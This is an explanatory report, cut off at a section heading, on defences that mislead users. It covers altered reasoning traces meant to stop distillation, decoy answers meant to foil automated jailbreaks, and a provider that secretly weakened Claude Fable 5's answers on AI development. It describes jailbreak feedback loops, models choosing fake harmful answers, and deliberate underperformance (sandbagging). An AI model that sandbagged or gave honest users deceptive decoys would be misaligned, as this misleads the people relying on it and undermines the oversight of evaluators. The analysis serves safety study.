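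The protection still makes the model less accurate for customers. At δ = 0.25, the student does only 1.4 points worse than when it copies the undefended teacher, which is within the variation between runs. At δ = 0.80, the student and the teacher both lose between nine and ten points. The strength is also hard to set, because raising δ from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the teacher's score by almost 12 more points. In one example at the strongest setting, the model was asked how old a girl would be in four years if she will be 16 in 12 years. It produced a trace of about a thousand blank lines and answered 20 instead of 8.

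The protection also depends on which student the copier trains and how he prepares his data. Qwen2.5-3B, a larger model from the same family as the stand-in used to train the adapter, reached 67.7% accuracy at CALA's strongest setting, slightly better than the defended teacher's 65.1% in that run. Antidistillation sampling held the same student to 54.3%. Dao and colleagues also tested a copier who discarded the fifth of the traces that were least probable under his model. At the strongest setting, this raised a Llama student's accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6% under CALA, and from 38.6% to 41.3% under antidistillation sampling. They have not tested a copier who paraphrases the traces or checks them for errors before training.

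### Deleting the sentences that guide the reasoning

Hartman and colleagues start from the problem that a copier can filter out traces that look odd. They describe the defence as a contest in which the provider chooses a set of altered traces D and the copier then chooses the best way A to train on them:

max over D in B, min over A in F, of E[ L(A(D)) ]

L is the error of the resulting student, F is the set of training methods available to the copier, and B contains only traces that are hard to tell from genuine ones. B replaces the utility constraint of earlier defences, and restricts how different the altered traces look rather than how useful they remain.

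Their method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), deletes whole sentences after the teacher has finished writing. It builds on earlier research by Bogdan and colleagues, who found that a few sentences in a trace, which they named thought anchors, have an unusually strong influence on everything that follows. Many of them set out a plan or express a doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and contain no calculation. TARS works as follows:

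1. The provider identifies the parts of the teacher's attention mechanism that repeatedly look back at a few earlier sentences. Attention is the means by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes.
2. It scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from these parts when the teacher processes much later sentences.
3. It classifies the sentences and deletes up to k of them. Expressions of uncertainty go first, then plans, then self-checks, then other steps. Within each class, the highest-scoring sentences go first. The statement of the problem and the final answer always stay.

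Because TARS doesn't change the final answer, the teacher's measured accuracy can't change. The provider doesn't need a stand-in student, and each trace requires only one extra pass through the teacher. Hartman and colleagues tested TARS with two teachers, of 7 and 12 billion parameters, and several small students. They report that students generally lost more accuracy as TARS deleted more sentences from the teacher's traces. Their comparisons with random deletions suggest that the choice of sentences matters.

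Another language model, Qwen3 8B, judged the quality of the traces, scoring them for coherence, fluency and completeness. The table gives the results for the seven-billion-parameter teacher, along with the average change in trace length, in tokens.

| Sentences removed (up to) | Score on MATH | Change in tokens on MATH | Score on GSM8K | Change in tokens on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 0 | 4.89 | 0 |
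| 5 | 4.34 | 142 | 4.68 | 116 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 289 | 3.12 | 256 |
| 15 | 3.32 | 411 | 1.73 | 379 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 690 | 1.06 | 437 |

Removing five sentences barely lowers the score. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, removing 15 sentences leaves very little to read. The teacher's accuracy is still 88.9% in every row, so it can't be used to judge what a person learning arithmetic would receive.

TARS can be easier to detect than antidistillation sampling. One sign of altered text is high perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. On MATH, TARS traces had 1.2 to 2.8 times the perplexity of the originals, while the ratio for antidistillation sampling never exceeded 1.07. But TARS traces stayed closer to the originals in vocabulary and meaning. Hartman and colleagues also simulated a copier who asks each question four times and keeps the longest trace, hoping for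 fewer deletions. This helped against antidistillation sampling but not against TARS.

### Alterations that users cannot notice

Someone copying a model can detect altered traces more easily than a customer can. Copiers collect thousands of traces and can compare their statistics, repeat questions and run automatic filters, whereas a customer usually reads one trace about one problem. If the provider hides its alterations well enough to deceive copiers, it will almost certainly deceive customers too.

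At high strength, antidistillation sampling can produce traces that nobody would trust, such as 300 repetitions of "Piston". Flaws in CALA's traces are harder to notice. At about 80% teacher accuracy, their fluency averaged 87.5 out of 100, but 14 of the 50 that Dao and colleagues checked by hand were not strictly valid. Six of those 14 led to a correct answer, so a customer who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong.

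The order in which TARS deletes sentences creates a further problem. Hartman and colleagues consider expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks safe to remove, on the grounds that they add no facts or calculations. But a reader uses them to judge how far to trust the rest. Suppose a model working out a drug dose writes "The patient needs 40 mg. Wait, that is the adult dose. She needs 10 mg." Without the middle sentence, the trace gives two doses and no reason to prefer either. If the model had written "I am not sure this formula applies to children", deleting that sentence would leave a calculation with no sign of doubt.

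The effect on users is much like that of distorted confidence scores. TARS first removes expressions of doubt, which are often the only measure users have of a language model's confidence.

### What further training undoes

Researchers have usually tested these defences by measuring the student model's performance as soon as it finishes copying. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would then train the student by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning behind correct attempts more likely. Companies that build reasoning models commonly use reinforcement learning after distillation.

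Their experiments suggest why. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% on three sets of maths problems after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. Distillation seems to give a student a wider range of approaches, so it sometimes solves problems it never could before. Reinforcement learning then makes the student use the successful approaches more often.

Javaheri and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling in two experiments. In the main one, the student was Qwen2.5-0.5B and the teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, Llama-3.2-3B copied a similarly trained Qwen2.5-7B and practised on harder problems. They altered the traces at strengths they call low, mild and high, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The table gives the students' average accuracy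 on the maths problem sets GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500.

| Student | Traces it copied | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| | Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| | Low | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| | Mild | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| | High | 13.1% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| | Unaltered | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| | Low | 17.1% | 22.3% |
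| | Mild | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The small Qwen student recovered everything it had lost to low or mild alteration. With high-strength alteration, it started 24.9 points behind the student that had copied unaltered traces and finished 6.3 points behind. Javaheri and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the student having learned from a very bad teacher.

This is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks, because copying helped the small Qwen student very little. The student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and copying unaltered traces beforehand raised that by only 0.3 points, though the gain on Minerva Math was 2.5 points. Altering the traces could therefore remove little lasting benefit, and reinforcement learning might have brought the student to about 40% whatever traces it had copied.

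Llama-3.2-3B did benefit from copying unaltered traces, which raised its final accuracy from 24.3% to 27.9%. With altered traces it finished at 22.3% at the low strength and 21.4% at the mild one, lower than if it had copied nothing. The gap between the students that copied altered and unaltered traces grew during reinforcement learning, from 1.4 to 5.6 points at the low strength and from 4.5 to 6.5 at the mild one. The defence worked here, although the paper's title suggests that such defences break easily. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can be effective in some cases, but suggest that the lasting damage may again come simply from a worse teacher.

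For customers, it makes little difference whether the student suffered from carefully chosen tokens or from a generally worse teacher, because the teacher they use is worse either way. With Llama-3.2-3B, weaker settings that harmed the teacher less had no noticeable effect on the student, even before reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably reject even the low setting, because a model with 90% accuracy would drop to 81%.

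All of these models are small. Javaheri and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to apply reinforcement learning after distillation to students with more than three billion parameters, and real copiers probably train models that are orders of magnitude larger. The Qwen and Llama results conflict, so they don't show whether a much larger student would recover. The experiments also cover only mathematics, where a program can check every answer. In legal drafting or medical advice, it would be harder for a copier to correct what a model had learned from altered traces, and for customers to notice that the traces were wrong. Javaheri and colleagues also didn't test DOGe, TARS or CALA, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would undo their effects.

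## Decoy answers to jailbreak attempts

Providers can also use misleading outputs against jailbreaking. Most train their models to refuse harmful requests, but some researchers propose returning harmless decoy answers instead.

### Why a refusal can help an attacker

Many jailbreak attempts are automated. One language model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and an evaluator model judges whether the response contains the harmful content. If it doesn't, the first model revises the prompt and tries again. A refusal helps the attacker because it reliably shows that the last prompt failed. If the evaluator mistakes a decoy for the harmful content, the attack stops and the attacker gets a worthless answer.

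Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak*, state the provider's aim as a formula. For a response r, let J(r) be 1 if the attacker's evaluator considers it harmful and 0 if not, and let H(r) be 1 if it really is harmful and 0 if not. The provider tries to maximise

E[ J(r) · (1 − H(r)) ]

The product is 1 only when a harmless response fools the evaluator. A refusal scores 0, and so does a harmful answer.

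To show that refusals help attackers, Zhao and colleagues examined automated attacks on a model behind a filter that refused suspicious requests. The filter stopped 88% of the first prompts, but 80% of the attacks had succeeded by the fourth attempt and all of them by the fifth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the total had to reach 100%. Some attacks might also have succeeded after several tries even without useful feedback.

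### ProAct

The defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, ProAct, uses three language models:

1. The first reads the whole conversation and votes several times on whether the request is malicious. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, it considers the request again. In a revised version from February 2026, the trigger is instead a refusal by the protected model.
2. The second writes the decoy. It sees only the topic of the request, so the attacker's wording can't trick it into writing something harmful.
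3. The third stands in for the attacker's evaluator. If the decoy doesn't convince it, it explains why, and the second model tries again.

Many of the decoys are strings of emoji or computer code, along with a claim that they encode the requested instructions. In one test, 91% of decoys convinced the stand-in evaluator. A separate judge based on GPT-5 gave them an average of 4.52 out of 5 for complying with the request.

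Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on GPT-4.1-mini and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using four attack programs and four collections of harmful requests. PAIR, TAP and DAGR refine single prompts, while X-Teaming plans whole conversations. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 92%" is the best of the 96 combinations, in which PAIR's success rate fell from 94% to 2%. X-Teaming was much harder to stop. On GPT-4.1-mini, with requests from the AIR-Bench collection, its success rate fell from 96% to 71%, while PAIR's fell from 75% to 1%.

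A more informative test kept the same detector and varied only the response. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over the four collections.

| Defence | DAGR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 91% |
| ProAct's detector, with refusals | 55% | 66% |
| ProAct's detector, with decoys | 37% | 57% |
| Filter on the model's outputs | 46% | 15% |
| Output filter and ProAct | 35% | 1% |

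Replacing refusals with decoys lowered DAGR's success rate by 18 points and X-Teaming's by about 10. In a larger test using all 3,817 AIR-Bench requests on the open model GPT-OSS, X-Teaming succeeded 86.6% of the time against the detector alone and 29.7% against ProAct. These comparisons support the argument about feedback much better than the count of successful attacks does. But the output filter alone, which deceives no one, stopped far more X-Teaming attacks on GPT-4.1-mini than ProAct did.

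On an average harmless request, the output filter used about 1,700 extra input tokens and 2,000 extra output tokens, while ProAct used 374 and three.

Zhao and colleagues used IFEval, a benchmark of whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format, to check that ProAct doesn't harm ordinary users. ProAct lowered scores by at most two percentage points, and the revised version didn't lower them at all. However, requests like one for a 300-word letter are unlikely to be mistaken for attacks, so the scores provide almost no evidence about how ProAct affects honest users whose questions sound dangerous.

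The revised trigger could be particularly bad for those users. Language models sometimes refuse harmless questions, and a system that replaces refusals with decoys could deceive the people who asked them. The system would also do nothing when a jailbreak worked at the first attempt, because there would be no refusal to replace.

### HoneyTrap

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, want the attacker to keep going, so that he wastes time and money. Their system consists of four language-model agents:

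- The Threat Interceptor delays its reply and keeps it vague.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding responses to make the attacker think he has almost succeeded.
- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and identifies the attacker's tactics.
- The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' work and adjusts the strength of the deception.

After each message, the system estimates how likely the conversation is to be malicious. In one example, a user asks in three successive messages whether politicians should be accountable, whether possible substance abuse among leaders deserves investigation, and whether we should learn from past leaders whose impairments affected their decisions. The estimate rises from 9% to 34% and then 55%, which is high enough to prompt a significant defensive response. The attacker in this example wants a defamatory article, but a historian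 could ask the same three questions honestly.

Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 100 hostile conversations of three to ten messages. All four models were well behind the best models when the paper appeared. With HoneyTrap, 5.7% to 14.0% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 11.4% to 26.4% with the best of four competing defences for each model.

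These figures rely on judgements by language models. In a check with human judges, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against HoneyTrap and 5% against Self-Reminder, a simple instruction telling the model to behave responsibly. With another language model as the judge, the rates were 7% and 2%. HoneyTrap's clear advantage was in misleading responses, which the human judges found in 54% of its conversations and 14% of Self-Reminder's.

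That measure doesn't show that HoneyTrap fooled anyone. Li and colleagues count a conversation as misled if at least one response scores exactly 2 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, and they count scores of 4 and above as successful attacks. An automated attacker with a similar evaluator would detect that it had not succeeded yet. It might well keep trying, as HoneyTrap is designed to make it do, but the provider would also have to pay for the longer conversation.

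To test HoneyTrap's effect on ordinary users, Li and colleagues ran 100 harmless conversations about subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Average quality scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.4. They conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without it. Responses take 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the system handles about 20% fewer requests in the same time.

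### A pharmacist's question

Neither paper measures what happens when an honest user receives a decoy. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks above what daily dose a heart drug becomes dangerous for a frail patient. In this invented case, the right answer is 2 mg. A poisoner might ask the same thing, so the detector flags the question. The service could respond in several ways:

- It refuses. The pharmacist knows she has no answer and opens a reference book, which takes a few minutes.
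- It gives a false figure of 8 mg. She may approve a prescription for 5 mg, and nothing in the answer warns her to check it.
- It writes four paragraphs about metabolism and individual variation without giving a figure. She may look elsewhere, or she may conclude that there is no firm limit.
- It returns a string of code. She probably thinks the service is broken and consults the book.

A wrong refusal can also do harm, especially to someone who needs help quickly. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets loses time if a chatbot refuses to discuss the dose. But the parent still knows to call a doctor or a poison centre, whereas a reassuring false answer might persuade him not to call anyone. The same problem arises when a provider secretly weakens answers without making them look like successful jailbreaks. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but later reversed the policy.

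### Decoys only when the provider is nearly certain

Defenders could reply that a provider should use decoys only when it is almost sure that a request is hostile. How sure it needs to be depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is hostile, b the extra harm prevented by deceiving an attacker instead of refusing him, and d the extra harm done by deceiving an honest user instead of refusing her. A decoy is better than a refusal on average only if p · b is greater than (1 − p) · d, which means

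p > d / (b + d)

If the extra harm from deceiving a pharmacist is 100 times the harm prevented by deceiving an attacker, p must be above 99%. Where an output filter already stops most attacks, decoys prevent less harm, so b is smaller and the threshold is even higher. The example of Adaptive Misinformation showed that even an accurate detector can flag far more honest requests than hostile ones.

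Taking more votes from the same detector doesn't solve this problem, because a model that mistakes the pharmacist's question for a poisoner's once will probably do so again when it rereads the same words. A better detector can't solve it either if it sees only those words. If 95% of the people who ask this question are pharmacists, nurses and worried relatives, the probability that a given person asking it is hostile is 5%, however dangerous the question sounds.

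*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes gathering more evidence before deciding. The protected model gives a safe response, while a second "bait" model adds vague, unusable material and follow-up questions to reveal the user's intentions. A pharmacist could explain why she was asking, but an attacker could give the same explanation. The paper reports no large-scale measurements, so it is unclear how often the questions would distinguish legitimate users from attackers.

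For some requests, a provider could reasonably be more than 99% sure that the user is malicious. Few honest people ask a public chatbot for complete instructions for making a nerve agent. Decoys limited to such requests might also keep much of their value against automated attackers, whose early prompts are often easy to recognise. The filter in Zhao and colleagues' test caught 88% of the first prompts in attacks that later succeeded, and a convincing decoy at that stage could have ended many of those attacks. Someone who carefully disguised their request from the start would be less likely to receive a decoy.

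### Decoys that are empty but not false

Another reply is that a decoy need not contain false information. HoneyTrap's instructions call for vague material that the attacker can't use, and ProAct's coded strings contain no medical or technical claims that a reader could act on. Both are safer for the pharmacist than a false dose.

However, an empty answer has to look complete. ProAct instructs the second model to emphasise that its response contains enough detail to fulfil the request, and forbids it to describe the response as non-functional. It also instructs the stand-in evaluator to reject answers without specific details, which pushes decoys towards looking specific. A long coded string can satisfy the evaluator without stating anything, but a decoy in plain language would have to sound informative, and an honest reader might rely on it.

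Other defenders deliberately supply false content. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, against attackers who remove the safety training. After the removal, the model gives confident, falsified answers that contain a "fatal flaw" but look like genuine ones. An honest user who received such an answer would be no more likely than an attacker to spot the flaw by reading it.

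Empty answers can also mislead, by omission. If the pharmacist asks which other medicines make the drug dangerous and a fluent reply mentions none, she may reasonably infer that there are none to worry about. An empty decoy is safe for her only if she notices it is empty, whereas after a plain refusal she knows immediately that she still needs an answer.

### Attackers who expect decoys

Once attackers know that decoys exist, they have to check any apparent success, and another language model may not be enough for that. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models and found that many preferred to give a fake harmful answer when offered a choice between faking, refusing and complying. In one example, a model explained how to make chemicals that don't exist. When told to produce such fakes, more capable models generally wrote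 more convincing ones, and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled all eight automated judges in the study.

The same study found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could reliably detect the deception. An attacker can see that activity in a downloaded open-weight model, but not as a customer of a closed service. An attacker without access to it needs expertise or a practical test to recognise a decoy. Computer code can often be checked by running it, but checking a chemical procedure could be expensive and dangerous for an amateur. Coded strings are among the easiest decoys to expose, because decoding them reveals no instructions.

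Evidence from computer security suggests that warning attackers about decoys helps them much more in some cases than in others. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested a defence called RedHerring, which plants fake weaknesses in software to distract AI agents looking for real ones. An agent warned that there might be decoys still spent about 30% of its output tokens on them, and it confirmed 37.2% fewer real weaknesses than an agent given the same warning but searching software without decoys. By contrast, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified honeypots (decoy computer systems set up to attract intruders) in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

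The difference probably arose because the first agent was warned only that decoys might exist and had to investigate each suspicious piece of code, whereas the second was told what to look for. A jailbreak defence that kept producing the same style of decoy would soon give attackers similar clues, so the provider would have to keep changing its decoys. ProAct's instructions call for varied strategies, but Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used existing attack programs with their original settings, not attackers who had adapted to decoys.

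Decoys also create uncertainty for honest users. In the RedHerring experiment, the warning reduced the number of real weaknesses the agent found even in software without decoys, partly because the agent treated genuine ones as possible decoys. A pharmacist who knew that her chatbot sometimes gave decoys would have similar reason to doubt its correct answers. Safety researchers have a more immediate problem, because they measure how safe a model is with the same automated judges that mistake decoys for successful jailbreaks.

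## Claude Fable 5's hidden degradation and its reversal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new language model, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, both versions have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, one of which deliberately made some answers worse without the user being told. About two days later, after many researchers had objected, Anthropic stopped hiding this restriction but kept it in place.

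### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic has since replaced the original passage in the system card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes it in full. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, which prepare enormous amounts of text and feed them to a new model
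- distributed training infrastructure, the software that divides the training among many processors
- the design of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well safeguarded. The worry had become more pressing because recent models could accelerate their own development, though Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also affect people who ignore the terms. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target, and that banning their accounts achieves almost nothing.

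Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Like an average accuracy figure, this small share can hide a large effect on a few customers. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, the affected 0.1% would get weakened answers about 30% of the time. Companies that train large models probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the share of their answers that was weakened may have been much lower. The estimate also covers every request the detector flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it doesn't show how many came from rivals.

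### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples, without explaining them or saying how it combined them. Each lets a provider change how a model behaves on some requests without altering the original weights.

**Prompt modification** changes the text before the model reads it. The provider might add an instruction to give only general advice, or remove details the model needs to answer well. The user sees their own message and the reply, but not the altered version. This is the simplest method, though the model may apply the added instruction too broadly or mention it in the reply.

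**Steering vectors** change the model's internal state while it writes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait, researchers often run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and mediocre solutions to the same problems. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector v, which the provider can add to the activations h at a chosen layer:

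h′ = h + αv

The setting α controls the strength. A small value nudges the model towards mediocre solutions, while a large one can make its text incoherent.

**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning**, or PEFT, retrains the model by means of a small add-on. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, the provider leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

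W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the add-on has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A provider could train it on weak solutions to machine-learning problems and switch it on only for flagged requests.

All three methods add little to the cost of an answer, and the provider has to run the detector whatever it does with flagged requests. The detector is hard to make precise because the skills for training a language model overlap with those for other work. Code that divides a training run among processors is much like code that divides up a weather simulation, and writing either takes ordinary logical reasoning.

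Anthropic's own tests show that such methods can do more damage than intended. In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. It compares these failures to "answer thrashing", in which an earlier model repeatedly wrote a different answer from the one it intended. The version that Anthropic launched caused no more apparent distress than the unmodified model, but this is little evidence of accuracy, since a model can give bad answers without showing distress. Anthropic expected the launched version to have minimal effects beyond the intended one, but gave no figure in its announcement for how much worse the weakened answers would be.

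### The three safeguards that were visible from the start

Fable 5 also had detectors for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported at the time that these used visible fallback from the first day. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests and the user received a notice. Programmers who sent flagged requests through the API got a refusal by default.

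| Subject of the request | At launch | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | No change |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | No change |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | No change |
| Frontier language-model development | A weakened Fable 5 answers, without a notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |

Anthropic's launch post described only the three visible safeguards and promised that users would know whenever a fallback occurred. The promise was literally true, because the hidden safeguard didn't involve a fallback. But a customer who read the post and not section 1.5 of the system card would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 always announced its restrictions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the omission "quite misleading".

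Several press accounts then mixed up the safeguards. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) said that suspected distillation requests would "now" fall back visibly, though they had done so since launch. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 had quietly passed requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic hadn't documented this. Fable 5 had actually answered those requests itself in a weakened state, and the system card disclosed the policy. The difference matters to users because an answer from Opus 4.8 is the normal output of a good model with published test results, whereas the quality of the weakened Fable 5 was unknown.

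### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy resembles the argument for giving decoy answers to jailbreaks, which is that a refusal helps attackers by showing them what failed. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK's AI Security Institute that improves prompts step by step based on whether a detector flags them. A rival who sees a notice can likewise reword a request until the notice disappears.

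To prevent this, the provider has to make the detector flag requests that only come close to the forbidden subject, many of which will be innocent. If the rival gets no notice, he can't easily find the edge of the forbidden area, so the provider can make that area smaller. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning as far as it goes. He thinks the hidden safeguard, judged only by the answers users received, was the gentlest option that met Anthropic's requirements. He also points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain outputs, in ways users can't see.

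*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic did not use it against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. One possible answer is that a weakened reply might still help someone attack a computer system, whereas Anthropic only needed to slow its rivals down.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would fool a serious competitor. One thought Chinese developers would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals, so the safeguard would deceive only ordinary people who lacked the resources to detect it. Another doubted that someone who had never seen Fable 5's best work on AI research could recognise a poorer version.

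For many engineering tasks, though, a competitor doesn't need to recognise hidden degradation. He can ask Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to speed up the same training program, time both results and keep the faster one. He then loses at most Fable 5's advantage over the next-best model he can use, plus the time he spends checking. Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 takes away the same advantage. The extra benefit of secrecy is therefore that it protects the detector from probing and wastes the time of people who don't compare models. A company that spends millions on a training run has a strong reason to compare them, but a student probably won't.

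### What secrecy cost legitimate users

Some critics objected to any restriction on AI research, so making the safeguard visible does not answer their objections. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the policy would hinder people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

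Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible cyber and biology filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) wrote that he believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

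A hidden safeguard is especially hard on legitimate users whose work is close to the forbidden subject. Research on how language models work internally, or on how to train them to be safer, needs much of the same code as building a new model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the detector.

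Suppose a university researcher is testing whether a change in the training data makes a small model more honest. She asks Fable 5 for code to spread the training over eight processors, and the detector wrongly flags her as a rival. The code runs but is mediocre, the small model learns badly, and she concludes that her idea doesn't work. If she had seen a notice, she would have known to check the code or use another model. Anthropic did say that affected users would still get helpful responses, but she couldn't find out how much help Fable 5 had withheld.

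One reader of the essay later encountered the visible version of the safeguard, which switched him from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He thought Opus 4.8's work was good, and said he would not have known about the switch without the notice. His experience suggests that the fallback model is often adequate, and that users can't be expected to detect a restriction from the quality of the answers.

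#### Reports that users could no longer make

Secrecy also prevents users from helping to correct the detector. Anthropic's earlier safeguards often flagged harmless requests, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits user complaints with making those safeguards more accurate. Users can't report mistakes that are hidden from them, so Anthropic would have lost both information about errors and pressure to fix them.

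Anthropic could still have examined a sample of flagged requests, but its staff would have seen only the words that had misled the detector, while a complaint from the university researcher would have explained what the code was for. The essay also warns that a provider could quietly extend a hidden safeguard to more subjects. Users might notice that the model had become worse at something, but they couldn't tell a wider restriction from an ordinary decline in quality.

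#### Doubt among users who were not affected

Like decoy answers, hidden degradation gives users reason to doubt answers that nobody has altered. Mowshowitz thinks this was the policy's worst effect. Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of requests, but he suggests that the senders of 3% might worry that theirs were affected, and that 10% or even 50% of organisations might share the worry. His figures are guesses, but they explain why he would prefer a visible safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often.

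Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and the hidden safeguard affects 3,000 of them, 2,700 from rivals and 300 by mistake. A visible safeguard that flags ten times as many requests and catches the same 2,700 from rivals also flags 27,300 legitimate ones, which is 91 times as many mistakes. But the users who sent those requests get an answer from Opus 4.8, know which model it came from and can complain. With the hidden safeguard, if Mowshowitz's guess of 3% is right, the senders of 300,000 requests a day wonder whether to trust the answer.

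Mowshowitz's preference seems right for people who can easily check an answer or try another model. People who urgently need Fable 5's full ability might prefer the hidden safeguard, since far fewer of them would lose that ability. But they would have to trust Anthropic's figures, which they had no way to check.

#### A model that underperforms on purpose

AI safety researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately performs below its ability. They worry that a future model might do this for its own reasons while appearing to cooperate. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model might undermine research at other AI developers. With the hidden safeguard on, Fable 5 would have done something outwardly similar by Anthropic's design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* concludes that users need to ask whether the company controlling a model is on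 their side, as well as whether the model is.

The safeguard also created a practical problem for outside researchers. Someone who tested Fable 5 for sandbagging on AI research tasks might have found some without being able to tell whether it came from the model's training or from the safeguard.

### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change in a statement to *Wired*, reported by Maxwell Zeff, and in a longer post from its ClaudeDevs account at 05:56 UTC on 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the *Wired* report and most of the post. Anthropic told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Requests about frontier language-model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and API users would receive a reason for any refusal. Willison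 welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret so that it could release the model quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and would produce "very few false positives", though it gave no false-positive rate. This reasoning agrees with the argument from feedback, but it also shows that secrecy was partly a substitute for a better detector.

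A Hacker News post by frb, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, reproduces the rest of the statement. Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard would be easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the detector improved, but it did not say how many more. It told users they could report mistakes through a feedback command in its programming tool Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API customers. It said it would use the reports to tune the detectors, which it could not have done while users didn't know that a detector had flagged them.

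On the same day, Anthropic rewrote the system card to describe the new safeguard. A list of changes at the front records that an earlier version existed, and the welfare section still discusses it, including the failures of the prototypes. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for reversing the policy without first defending it in public. He was less impressed by the explanation, which he thought should have said more about how the company came to make the mistake.

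### What visible fallback costs in accuracy

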